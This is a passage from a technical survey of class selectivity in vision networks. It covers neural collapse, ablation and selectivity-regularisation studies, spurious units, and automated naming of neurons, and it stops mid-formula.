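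If training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly, the last hidden layer becomes very regular. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this *neural collapse*. They trained three families of networks on seven datasets, including ImageNet, for 300 or 350 passes through the data, and found four tendencies. The activations for images of one class gather around the average for that class. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle. The output weights for each class line up with that class's average. Finally, the network's decision reduces to choosing the class whose average is closest. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches

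−1 / (C − 1)

which is the widest spacing that C directions can all have from each other. For three classes the angle is 120 degrees, and for 1,000 it is barely more than a right angle.

A weaker form of this appears before the last layer. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) found that, in networks with six hidden layers, the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them fell with depth and, at every layer, with further training. But the variability within classes increased at the same time by a different, topological measure. A low ratio therefore does not necessarily mean that all photographs of goldfish produce nearly the same activations.

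The evidence also comes mostly from training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 does not collapse in the same way on test images. Researchers often characterise a unit by ranking validation images, so they should expect its activations to be much less tidy than the theory describes.

### From selective layers to selective units

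Probes and neural collapse concern a layer as a whole. Neither implies that any single unit is class-selective. Let *a* be the list of activations in the last hidden layer and W the table of output weights, so that the scores are W*a* plus constants. Now rotate the activations with a matrix Q and rotate the weights to match. Since QᵀQ leaves everything unchanged,

(WQᵀ)(Q*a*) = W*a*

Rotating a layer's activations and adjusting the next layer's weights to match can make each new unit a mixture of all the old ones without changing the scores, the predictions, the loss or the performance of the best possible linear probe. Papyan and colleagues' definition of neural collapse also holds under any rotation.

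A collapsed layer can have selective or unselective units, even if its activations are never negative, as after a ReLU. For example, layers A and B, from two different networks, might each have three units and respond to three classes. In layer A, all images of class 1 give the activations (3, 0, 0), those of class 2 give (0, 3, 0) and those of class 3 give (0, 0, 3). In layer B, the three classes give (0, 3, 3), (3, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 0). Subtracting each unit's average across the classes puts class 1 at (2, −1, −1) in layer A and (−2, 1, 1) in layer B. In both layers, these centred class averages have the equal lengths and 120-degree angles of neural collapse. If the output weights equal the centred averages, both networks give an image of class 1 the scores 6, −3 and −3. But every unit has a class selectivity index of 1 in layer A and 0.33 in layer B. With 1,000 classes, a unit that is inactive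 for one class and equally active for all others would have an index close to zero.

Bau and colleagues applied random rotations to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and counted how many different concepts the rotated units detected. The number fell by 80% after a full rotation, and partial rotations caused smaller losses that grew with the amount of rotation. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions of the activation space, the rotated units should have matched about as many concepts as the originals. The original units therefore match more concepts than random directions do, although this does not show that they are the best possible directions.

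Training produced this alignment even though the network does not need it to classify. Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes, rotated their output and retrained the layers above from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after retraining without the rotation and 50.3% before retraining.

A likely reason is the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so treats the units' axes differently from other directions. If two units have the values (3, −3) before the ReLU, it outputs (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (4.24, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −3). Because the order of rotation and ReLU matters, a network cannot simply rotate a hidden layer before the ReLU and compensate afterwards, as a purely linear network can. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse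 in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that the ratio of spread within classes to spread between them also falls from layer to layer in linear networks. Class information can thus build up with depth even when there is no reason for single units to carry it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, proved that the ReLU leads to selective units in a network with one hidden layer, fixed output weights and two classes. After enough training, a constant fraction of the units are active for nearly every image of one class and almost none of the other. The initial weights determine which class a unit ends up with. A small initial preference grows because only images that activate a unit contribute to its gradient, and the two classes push its weights in opposite directions.

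Once a unit is active mainly for one class, it learns mainly from photographs of that class and picks up whatever they contain, including backgrounds that are equally common in the other class. In a linear network, the two classes always contribute equally, so their common background cancels out. Zhang and colleagues also trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 pictures with added red pixels unrelated to the label, and the colours in visualisations of its learned features changed visibly. A unit selective for fish might similarly detect some features that do not help to recognise fish.

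The theorem covers only two classes, so it doesn't show whether a unit in a large network will prefer one class or half of them. Zhang and colleagues examined this in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. After training, most classes activated the average unit rarely and a few activated it often, which resembles layer A more than layer B. Their smaller simulations showed related effects with activation functions other than ReLU, so the important property may be that the function acts on each unit separately.

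The strength of the effect depends on the architecture. Bau and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation than in one without it, even though its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% compared with about 50.0%). They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes during training. Their finding fits the lower class selectivity that Morcos and colleagues measured under batch normalisation. Cammarata reports an even larger difference between two versions of InceptionV1. The researchers who first studied the original could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Both versions have to separate the classes by their last layer, so that requirement alone does not make neurons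 interpretable. Outside vision, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons in language models add two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

### Transformers and models trained without labels

Vision transformers allow a test of the patch-size explanation. A transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on, so an early unit could in principle respond to a whole fish. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) labelled the units of four vision transformers with the same 12-layer architecture but different training. For each unit, an automatic method chose the word that best fit the unit's top images, as judged by CLIP, from a list of 20,000 common English words.

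Concepts appeared in the same order in the transformers as in convolutional networks. Colours dominated the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, textures were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated towards the end. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubled from fewer than 100. In the first layer of the transformer trained with class labels, 19 units had the label "green", whereas labels in the later layers usually occurred only once or twice. The small patches of convolutional networks therefore cannot be the only reason for the progression. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts take several non-linear steps to compute.

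Their method shows what kinds of things the labelled units respond to, but it cannot show whether later layers have more interpretable units, because they kept only the units whose label fit better than the average for their layer, about two in five in every layer. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, measured selectivity for the orientation of edges, which Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex. During training, the early and middle layers of vision transformers gained units selective for orientation, while the deeper layers lost selectivity for it.

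Class-related units also occur in earlier layers. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that at every layer of a transformer some neurons contribute more to particular classes. This is compatible with low class selectivity in the early layers, because a unit that detects the color orange could contribute a great deal to the score for goldfish while responding just as strongly to oranges and basketballs.

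Two of Dorszewski and colleagues' four transformers, DINOv2 and MAE, learned from images without class labels or captions. MAE learns by filling in missing parts of pictures, and DINOv2 learns to match its own descriptions of images. Objects and organisms still appeared mainly in their later layers, so the general progression does not require the loss in the derivation above. However, the self-supervised networks that Bau and colleagues examined in 2017, which learned from tasks such as colouring grey photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles, had many units for textures and few for objects. DINOv2 trained on 142 million images with a much better method, and a model may have to represent objects to do well on its task.

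Training with labels seems to tie more units to the labeled classes. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compared DINOv2 with a supervised transformer of the same architecture, measuring how well single dimensions distinguish groups of ImageNet classes. The score is the probability that a dimension ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. For fish, 39 dimensions of the supervised model scored above 0.7, compared with 10 in DINOv2. For primates, the numbers were 107 and 30. The best single dimension for fish was nearly as good in DINOv2 (0.74) as in the supervised model (0.77), though neither is close to detecting fish reliably. The two models were also trained on different images, so labels may not account for the whole difference.

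The advantage of labels may be limited to the classes they name. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) searched audio models for neurons specific to classes from tasks the models had not been trained on. The self-supervised model had such neurons for nearly all classes in most tasks, and it had about twice as many of them as the supervised model. In one task, the supervised model had them for only 49% of the classes.

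Further training on a new set of classes changes the units in a similar way. Dorszewski and colleagues trained their transformers further on microscope images of eight kinds of blood cell, which differ mainly in colour and shape. The share of units for colours and textures rose, and the share for objects and organisms fell.

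## Does a network need its class-selective units?

Training produces class-selective units, but the trained network may not depend on them. The most direct test is *ablation*, in which researchers set a unit's activation to zero for every image and measure how much worse the network performs. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2023. Some of the disagreement between them comes from the meaning of "need", because a trained network may rely on a unit that it could have learned to do without.

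### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three networks: a small one trained to recognize handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they compared the class selectivity index with how much the network's loss on test images rose when they removed the unit. If the networks relied mostly on selective units, removing units with a higher index would raise the loss more.

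The rank correlation between units' class selectivity and their importance to the network, which is 1 when the two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. Mutual information predicted importance no better than selectivity did.

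Other experiments in the same paper supported this conclusion. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels can only memorise their training images, and they lost accuracy faster than normal networks as the researchers removed units. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and data, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods for studying such units one at a time "may be misleading". They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that detects fish scales could therefore be important even if selectivity for fish is a poor guide to importance.

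### Losses on particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on a few classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. For example, they removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

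Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so a loss of 23 points on one of 365 classes lowers it by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. In a network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, removing a unit could leave the network unable to recognise goldfish and still lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

Effects like the bed unit's were common. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, and removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50. Removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, as in the earlier study, but reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for each class. It was right for only 38% of the units in networks it had not been trained on, though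 that is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, because any disturbance hurts some class more than the others. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random directions in the layer's activation space. Removing one did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a unit, so the concentrated losses are a property of the units themselves.

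Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, also removed groups of units from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to classify the same 365 scenes. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on that class in training images. They then removed the top units together and tested the network on new images. The table shows the results for ski resorts. The middle column gives the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from all other scenes, on a balanced test where guessing scores 50%.

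| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network rarely mistakes other scenes for ski resorts, these scores mean that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts when intact and about 7% with 20 units removed. The results were similar for other classes, and removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average.

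Bau and colleagues' result is strong evidence that a class can depend on a few units, but they chose the units by their effect on the class, not by their selectivity. The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, all of which appear in many other scenes. Across the layer, units that mattered to many classes matched human concepts better than units that mattered to only one class or none.

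*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why selectivity predicts importance so poorly. The class selectivity index uses only activations, but a channel can be very active for a class and still lower that class's score. Melander and colleagues ranked the channels of a ResNet-50 by their contribution, which combines a channel's activation with the effect of that activation on the output. Removing about 2% of the channels, chosen by their contribution to the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they chose channels by activation instead, they had to remove more of them to stop the network from recognizing a class.

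### How redundancy hides importance

Removing units one at a time underestimates the importance of units that duplicate each other. Suppose a photograph's goldfish score is 5 points ahead of the next class, and two nearly identical units each add 4 points to that lead. Removing one unit cuts the lead to 1 point, so the network still classifies the photograph as a goldfish, but removing both puts goldfish 3 points behind. An experimenter who removed the units separately would see no change in accuracy and might conclude that neither matters.

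The loss is more sensitive than accuracy, but it also understates their importance. With only two classes to choose from, the loss for this photograph is

log(1 + exp(−lead))

which is 0.007 for the intact network, 0.31 without one unit and 3.05 without both. Removing one unit therefore reveals only about a tenth of the damage that removing both would do.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that real networks have such redundancy. They removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Some classes do not depend on any one unit. *Linking in Style* (2024) found no single unit in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 that affected recognition of Border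 Collies when altered. Whole layers can be partly redundant too. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) found that transformers trained on ImageNet lost all their accuracy only after more than half of their layers were ablated.

Redundancy can also reverse a conclusion about selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study by Amjad and colleagues. Their results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues when they removed units one at a time, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed many units together.

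A unit's measured importance also depends partly on the value that replaces its activation. In the CIFAR-10 network, fixing units at their average activation hurt performance more than fixing them at zero.

Even a perfect ablation can't show whether a network could have learned to classify just as well without ever having a class-selective unit. Ablation removes the unit from a network whose other units developed alongside it, so the damage shows only how much that network relies on the unit.

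### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training itself. They added a term to the loss that rewards or penalises class selectivity:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

To calculate the mean selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos averaged the class selectivity index over the units in each convolutional layer, then averaged the results over the layers so that wide layers did not dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be class-selective. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. With α = −1, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 0.35 to the loss, and reducing it to 0.22 lowers the loss by 0.13.

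The experiments used a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and two other networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 runs for each setting. The table shows the effect of reducing selectivity. Some of the values after the reduction are approximate because the paper gives them as ratios.

| Network | Usual mean selectivity | Reduced to | Change in accuracy |
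|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | about −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | about −1 point |

The best-known result is the improvement from 51.6% to 53.6% in the first row, but it occurred on only one of the two datasets. The table as a whole better supports the weaker claim that selectivity can fall substantially with little or no loss of accuracy.

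Encouraging selectivity was much more harmful than discouraging it. Even the smallest positive value tested, α = 0.1, lowered the ResNet18's accuracy, and at α = 5 it fell to about 25%. In the ResNet20, encouraging selectivity also produced many dead units. Leavitt and Morcos suspected that these were the cause of the lower accuracy, so they switched to leaky ReLUs, which eliminated the dead units but hardly improved accuracy.

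Part of the reason may be a shortage of units. Each layer in ResNet18's first block has 64 channels. If each channel responded to just one class, at least 136 of the 200 classes would have no channel in that layer. A channel at that stage is more useful if it detects an edge or a colour that many classes share.

Accuracy on ordinary test images is also only one measure of performance. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a review, describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which less selective networks coped better with natural changes to the images, while more selective networks could better resist adversarial attacks. These attacks alter an image, often too slightly for people to notice, to make the network misclassify it.

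### Checking that selectivity had not just moved

The penalty applies to individual units, so a network could in principle avoid it by rotating its activations, which would move the selectivity into weighted combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether this happened in two ways.

They first compared networks trained with and without the penalty using canonical correlation analysis, which measures how different two layers are while ignoring rotations. Networks that start from different random weights never match exactly, so they used the distance between networks trained with the same penalty as a baseline. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, networks trained with it should have been about as far from normal networks as from each other. Instead, they were significantly further from normal networks than from each other at every setting except the weakest penalty in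 the ResNet18.

For the second check, they searched for the rotation of each layer that made its units most selective. This maximum selectivity also fell as the penalty became stronger, so most of the network had lost selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

In the last two convolutional layers of both networks tested, however, the maximum was almost the same regardless of the penalty's strength. Low selectivity in these layers' units may therefore mean only that the class information had moved into combinations of units. This fits the layers' position just before the output layer, which needs linearly separable classes.

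The checks also make it less likely that the network lowered a unit's index in a simpler way, by adding a constant to all of the unit's activations. Doing so would not change how well the unit distinguishes the classes. Neither check is sensitive to such a constant, so adding one could not by itself produce their results.

### The first pass through the data

It is puzzling that networks learn class selectivity if they can do without so much of it. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity rises sharply in all four blocks of a ResNet-50 during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), then falls in all but the last. By the end of training, the mean selectivity index is about 0.7 in the last block, 0.4 in the third, and between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first two.

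To test whether the surge matters, they applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three blocks, with α = −20. Networks penalized from the start performed significantly worse than normal ones and did not catch up in 60 epochs. Networks penalized only after one pass through the training data, or only from the fifth epoch onwards, did almost as well as normal ones.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity in these blocks is a remnant of early training. They found that the activations of early and late blocks are unusually similar at first, which suggests the network is still close to linear. They speculate that all the blocks then learn crude class-selective shortcuts together, and the later blocks build on the earlier blocks' shortcuts.

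The evidence that networks need the early surge in selectivity is weaker than the evidence that the surge occurs. With α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.4 adds 8 to the loss, while guessing evenly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of log(1,000), or about 6.9. The penalty can therefore outweigh the classification task early in training. Encouraging selectivity during the first epochs also reduced accuracy, so the harm may come from strong interference in either direction. When the researchers removed the penalty after four epochs, the networks recovered by about epoch 20, so an early surge is not essential for reaching normal accuracy.

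A penalty of α = −1 made little difference even from the start. The results are therefore compatible with those of Leavitt and Morcos, whose ResNet18 did best at that strength.

### Early layers and last layers

Ranadive and colleagues never penalised selectivity in the last block, because they assumed that the block needs it. Their ablations support this assumption. In trained networks, they removed channels block by block, in random order or starting with the most selective. Removing random channels did more damage in the first three blocks, whereas in the last block removing selective channels did more damage throughout training.

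Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers of a ResNet-50. Redundancy could explain the difference, since they removed one unit at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues removed increasingly large groups of units. If several units in the last block help to recognise the same fish, the network can still recognise it after losing any one of them, but not after losing them all.

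Leavitt and Morcos also tried penalising selectivity in only the first three or only the last three layers of their networks. Reducing selectivity in the first three layers raised the ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on the ResNet20's. Reducing it in the last three layers raised the ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, and only when the penalty was weak, but lowered the ResNet20's. Encouraging selectivity in the last three layers reduced accuracy in both networks.

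The case that networks can do without class selectivity is therefore strongest for the early and middle layers after the first epoch. It is weakest for the last layers, where selective units are most common. Those layers must make the classes separable, and trained networks rely on their selective units there, although combinations of less selective units might also separate the classes.

The training experiments date from 2020 and 2023 and used only convolutional classifiers. Recent evidence comes mainly from ablation studies, such as Melander and colleagues' work on ResNet-50. Dravid and colleagues report that neurons that recur across independently trained models tend to be more selective than the rest, and that a language model performs much worse without them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still describes the dispute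 in terms of the two ablation studies from 2018.

### Important units and understandable units

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. They think researchers favour it because it is easy to grasp, and recommend studying patterns across many units instead.

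This is a good reason not to infer importance from selectivity, but a unit can be easy to understand without being important. If a network had ten identical units for fish scales, it could lose any one of them without harm, and a person could still understand all ten. Morcos and colleagues found that ablations in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks did more damage in the early layers, where class selectivity is lowest, than in the later ones.

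A change in training can also make a network much less interpretable with little loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with dropout in its last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of that layer's channels for each batch of training images. The network was only 2 points less accurate than one without dropout in that layer, but far fewer of its units matched a human concept. Class information was spread over many units, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class by much less than in the network without dropout.

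Leavitt and Morcos also warn that people can feel they understand a network when they do not. Their main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Many of these maps looked convincing, yet some methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. In one experiment, the maps did not help people predict a network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos therefore recommend controlled experiments with human participants for any method meant to inform people. Ablation cannot replace these experiments because it measures only what the network loses.

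## Does a unit's preferred class tell us what the unit detects?

A unit may detect a pattern that isn't part of the object its preferred class names. ImageNet's photographs of tench, a large fish, typically show someone holding it up. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) introduced classifiers that score small patches of a picture separately, so researchers can see which patches count as evidence for a class. For tench, the evidence was often fingers in front of a greenish background, so a unit that prefers tench might respond to hands.

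### What top images leave open

Suppose that a unit's activation depends on only two features:

activation = *s* × scales + *w* × water

Here "scales" and "water" are each 1 if the photograph shows the feature and 0 if it does not. If all of the unit's top images show both features and produce an activation of 3, we know only that *s* + *w* = 3. The unit could respond to scales alone (*s* = 3, *w* = 0), to water alone (*s* = 0, *w* = 3) or to both equally (*s* = *w* = 1.5). More photographs of fish in water would not tell us which, but a photograph of a fish on grass would give us *s*, and one of an empty pond would give us *w*.

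A unit may also need both features at once, which adds a third term, *b* × scales × water. The table shows the activations of three possible units.

| Picture | Unit for scales | Unit for water | Unit that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish in water | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fish on grass | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty pond | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In a dataset without fish on grass or empty ponds, all three units would have the same top images and the same class selectivity index. A single edit is not always enough to tell them apart. Replacing the water with grass deactivates both the water unit and the unit that responds only to fish and water together, so an experimenter also has to remove the fish and keep the water to distinguish those two.

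### Changing one unit at a time

*Linking in Style* changes a unit's activation and observes how a generated picture changes. The researchers used StyleGAN-XL, an image generator that covers all of ImageNet's classes, to make 5,000 pictures for each of several classes. They recorded each picture's 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, then fitted a linear regression that predicts the generator's internal code from these activations. They could then start with one picture's activations, vary a single unit between its lowest and highest observed values while keeping the others fixed, and generate the matching pictures.

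Researchers examined five dog breeds, with 100 pictures of each: Chihuahuas, pugs, Weimaraners, schnauzers and Border Collies. After changing a unit, they ran the resulting picture through the classifier and counted the unit as relevant to the breed if the breed's probability changed by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to only one breed, but a few were relevant to several. Changing the unit relevant to the most breeds altered traits such as colour or snout length, sometimes enough to change the predicted breed. Such a unit might have its highest average activation for pugs, but "pug detector" would be a poor description if it also tracked snout length in Chihuahuas. Changing another unit altered the cap size of several kinds of fungi.

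The researchers trained a model to outline parts such as ears, legs and eyes, and compared the parts before and after each change. A few units affected almost only the legs or the ears, but most were less specific, and many affected several parts together.

The experiment holds the other units fixed, but the rest of the picture can still change. The regression learns which features occur together in the generated pictures, so if short snouts usually come with round heads, changing one unit may change both. The method also works only on generated pictures so far. The breeds used were similar, and the researchers expect that more diverse classes would shift the results from fine details towards larger differences.

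### The object or its surroundings

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked online workers to judge whether units respond to the object that a class names or to something around it. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, because units in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five units in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the class score, measuring each unit's contribution as its average activation for the class multiplied by its output weight.

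For each unit, the workers saw five highly activating images that the network had assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps of where the unit was active, and copies of the images that a program had altered to activate the unit more strongly. Five workers then decided whether the unit focused on the main object, a separate object or the background.

For 160 of the 1,160 units (14%), the majority of workers chose a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi call these units spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For space bars, miniskirts and seat belts, all five units were spurious. The 232 classes were not a typical sample because they included the easiest and hardest ones for classifiers, but *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reported similar results for all 1,000 classes. In that study, workers judged 630 of 5,000 class-unit pairs (13%) to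 be spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious unit.

The other units responded to the object, but we can't tell from this result which part of it they responded to. For a fish unit, "main object" could mean the scales, fins or eyes.

Two of Singla and Feizi's examples show how a class label or a heatmap can mislead. A spurious unit shared by the titi (monkey) and junco (bird) classes responded to tree branches, so sorting its images by class would produce an odd mixture of monkeys and birds. Another unit's heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. The altered images showed that this unit responded to the wires, because the program had strengthened them and not the cougar.

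Singla and Feizi also tested how much each region matters by adding noise to it. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6. This comes close to varying one factor while leaving the rest of the picture alone, but it measures the classifier's accuracy, not a unit's activation, and the regions were identified using a different network. The results show that water helps this classifier recognise drakes, so units that respond to water are likely to appear selective for ducks.

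### Units that combine several subjects

Some units respond to subjects with no obvious part in common. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, looked for such units in a close variant of AlexNet. Ordinary image synthesis tends to merge everything a unit responds to into one confusing picture, so they tried to show each type of image separately. They took the 1,000 validation images that most activated a hidden unit and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then synthesised one picture per cluster, starting from the average of the 15 images nearest to its centre.

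For one unit in the first 4,096-neuron layer, the pictures still looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most included both, along with whales and sharks, and Nguyen and colleagues suggested calling it a "something underwater" unit. Other units in the two 4,096-neuron layers also seemed to blend very different subjects, while units in the convolutional layers often showed a single object.

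Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether these units combine several features or whether their clusters were impure, and two other visualisation methods did not resolve the question. A unit might also detect something simple that all of the scenes share, such as blue water, as in the proposal that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The unit's preferred class would then depend mostly on which animal's photographs are bluest.

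Even an output unit, whose class is certain, can respond to things that appear alongside its class. The clusters for the "fishing reel" unit included reels beside fish and people holding fishing rods. When the researchers started the synthesis for this unit from a photograph of a fish on grass, the program added more fish instead of a reel. AlexNet had apparently learned that fish are evidence for fishing reels, just as other classifiers learned that fingers are evidence for tench.

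### Where a unit is active and what activates it

Heatmaps show where a unit is active, but in a transformer the cause can be elsewhere in the image because patches exchange information. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied this in CLIP in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. They examined dictionary elements instead of single units, but the problem is the same for both. They traced the contributions to each activation back through the network to find the image patches that produced it.

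One element, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The contributions to its activation came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and it fired only when there was also a frowning face. An element for roaring faces similarly needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. Both resemble the unit in the table above that needs two features at once. A list of top images would not show that both features are required.

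To check their method, Han and colleagues added patches of the original picture to a blank one, one at a time. Adding the patches with the largest traced contributions restored an element's activation much better than adding those where the element was most active. They also inspected the first 100 elements in each layer by hand. Elements whose activation appeared in a different place from its cause were rare before the ninth layer but reached about 14% in layer 22, near the end of the network. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements were subjective. A mostly blank picture is also unlike anything in the training data, so the insertion test is better for comparing the two methods than for showing what an element responds to in ordinary photographs.

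### Automated names

A single layer can have thousands of units, so researchers increasingly use other models to label them. In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) covered different parts of a unit's top images and measured how its activation changed, to find the regions that mattered most. They then used the language model GPT-3 to generate phrases describing each class, and CLIP to choose the phrase that best matched the regions on average.

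Such a name can describe a class because GPT-3 wrote the vocabulary's phrases separately for each class. Two of the units that mattered most for greenhouses were named "a structure made of glass or transparent material" and "a space for plants that is protected from the outside environment". The second name defines a greenhouse and does not describe a visual pattern.

Averaging scores over the top images also favours the class over the feature. Suppose a unit detects scales and its top ten photographs all show fish. A matching model might give "fish" a score of 0.9 for every photograph, but give "scales" 0.9 for six close-ups and only 0.3 for four distant shots, for an average of 0.66. The unit would then be named "fish". A unit that detected water would get the same name if its top photographs were similar. Cropping the images to the important regions, as Zhao and colleagues did, reduces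 this problem but does not remove it when the features overlap.

A name that fits a unit's top images may also describe little else that the unit responds to. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) removed each unit of a ResNet-50 in turn and measured the effect on accuracy and loss for every validation image. In the last block, the 100 images that activated a unit most accounted for only about 2% of its total effect, and the top tenth of all images accounted for 39%. One unit in this block was most active for snowmobiles, skis and sleds, but at lower activations it responded to dogs and similar animals. Methods that named it from its top images missed the dogs. The unit might be responding to snow in both groups, since people often photograph sled dogs in snow, but class labels are not enough to tell.

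### Checking names over the whole range

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested names for units on images from the whole range of activations. They took 100 units from the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer, and named each with five automated methods. Online workers then marked the images that showed the named thing. For each of the 1,000 pairs of a unit and a name, three workers judged each of 180 images.

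Most named things are rare, so a random sample of 180 images might include no examples. The researchers therefore chose informative images more often and corrected for this in the calculation. They also estimated that workers were wrong about 23% of the time and allowed for these mistakes. The final score is the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the named thing.

Even the best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2, so a name accounts for about 4% of the variation (the correlation squared). Workers' mistakes explain part of the low correlation, but in an automated check without workers, the best method still reached only 0.24 for the ResNet-50 and 0.30 for the transformer.

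A low correlation does not necessarily make a name wrong. For something that appears in a share *p* of the images,

correlation = (m_with − m_without) / SD × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

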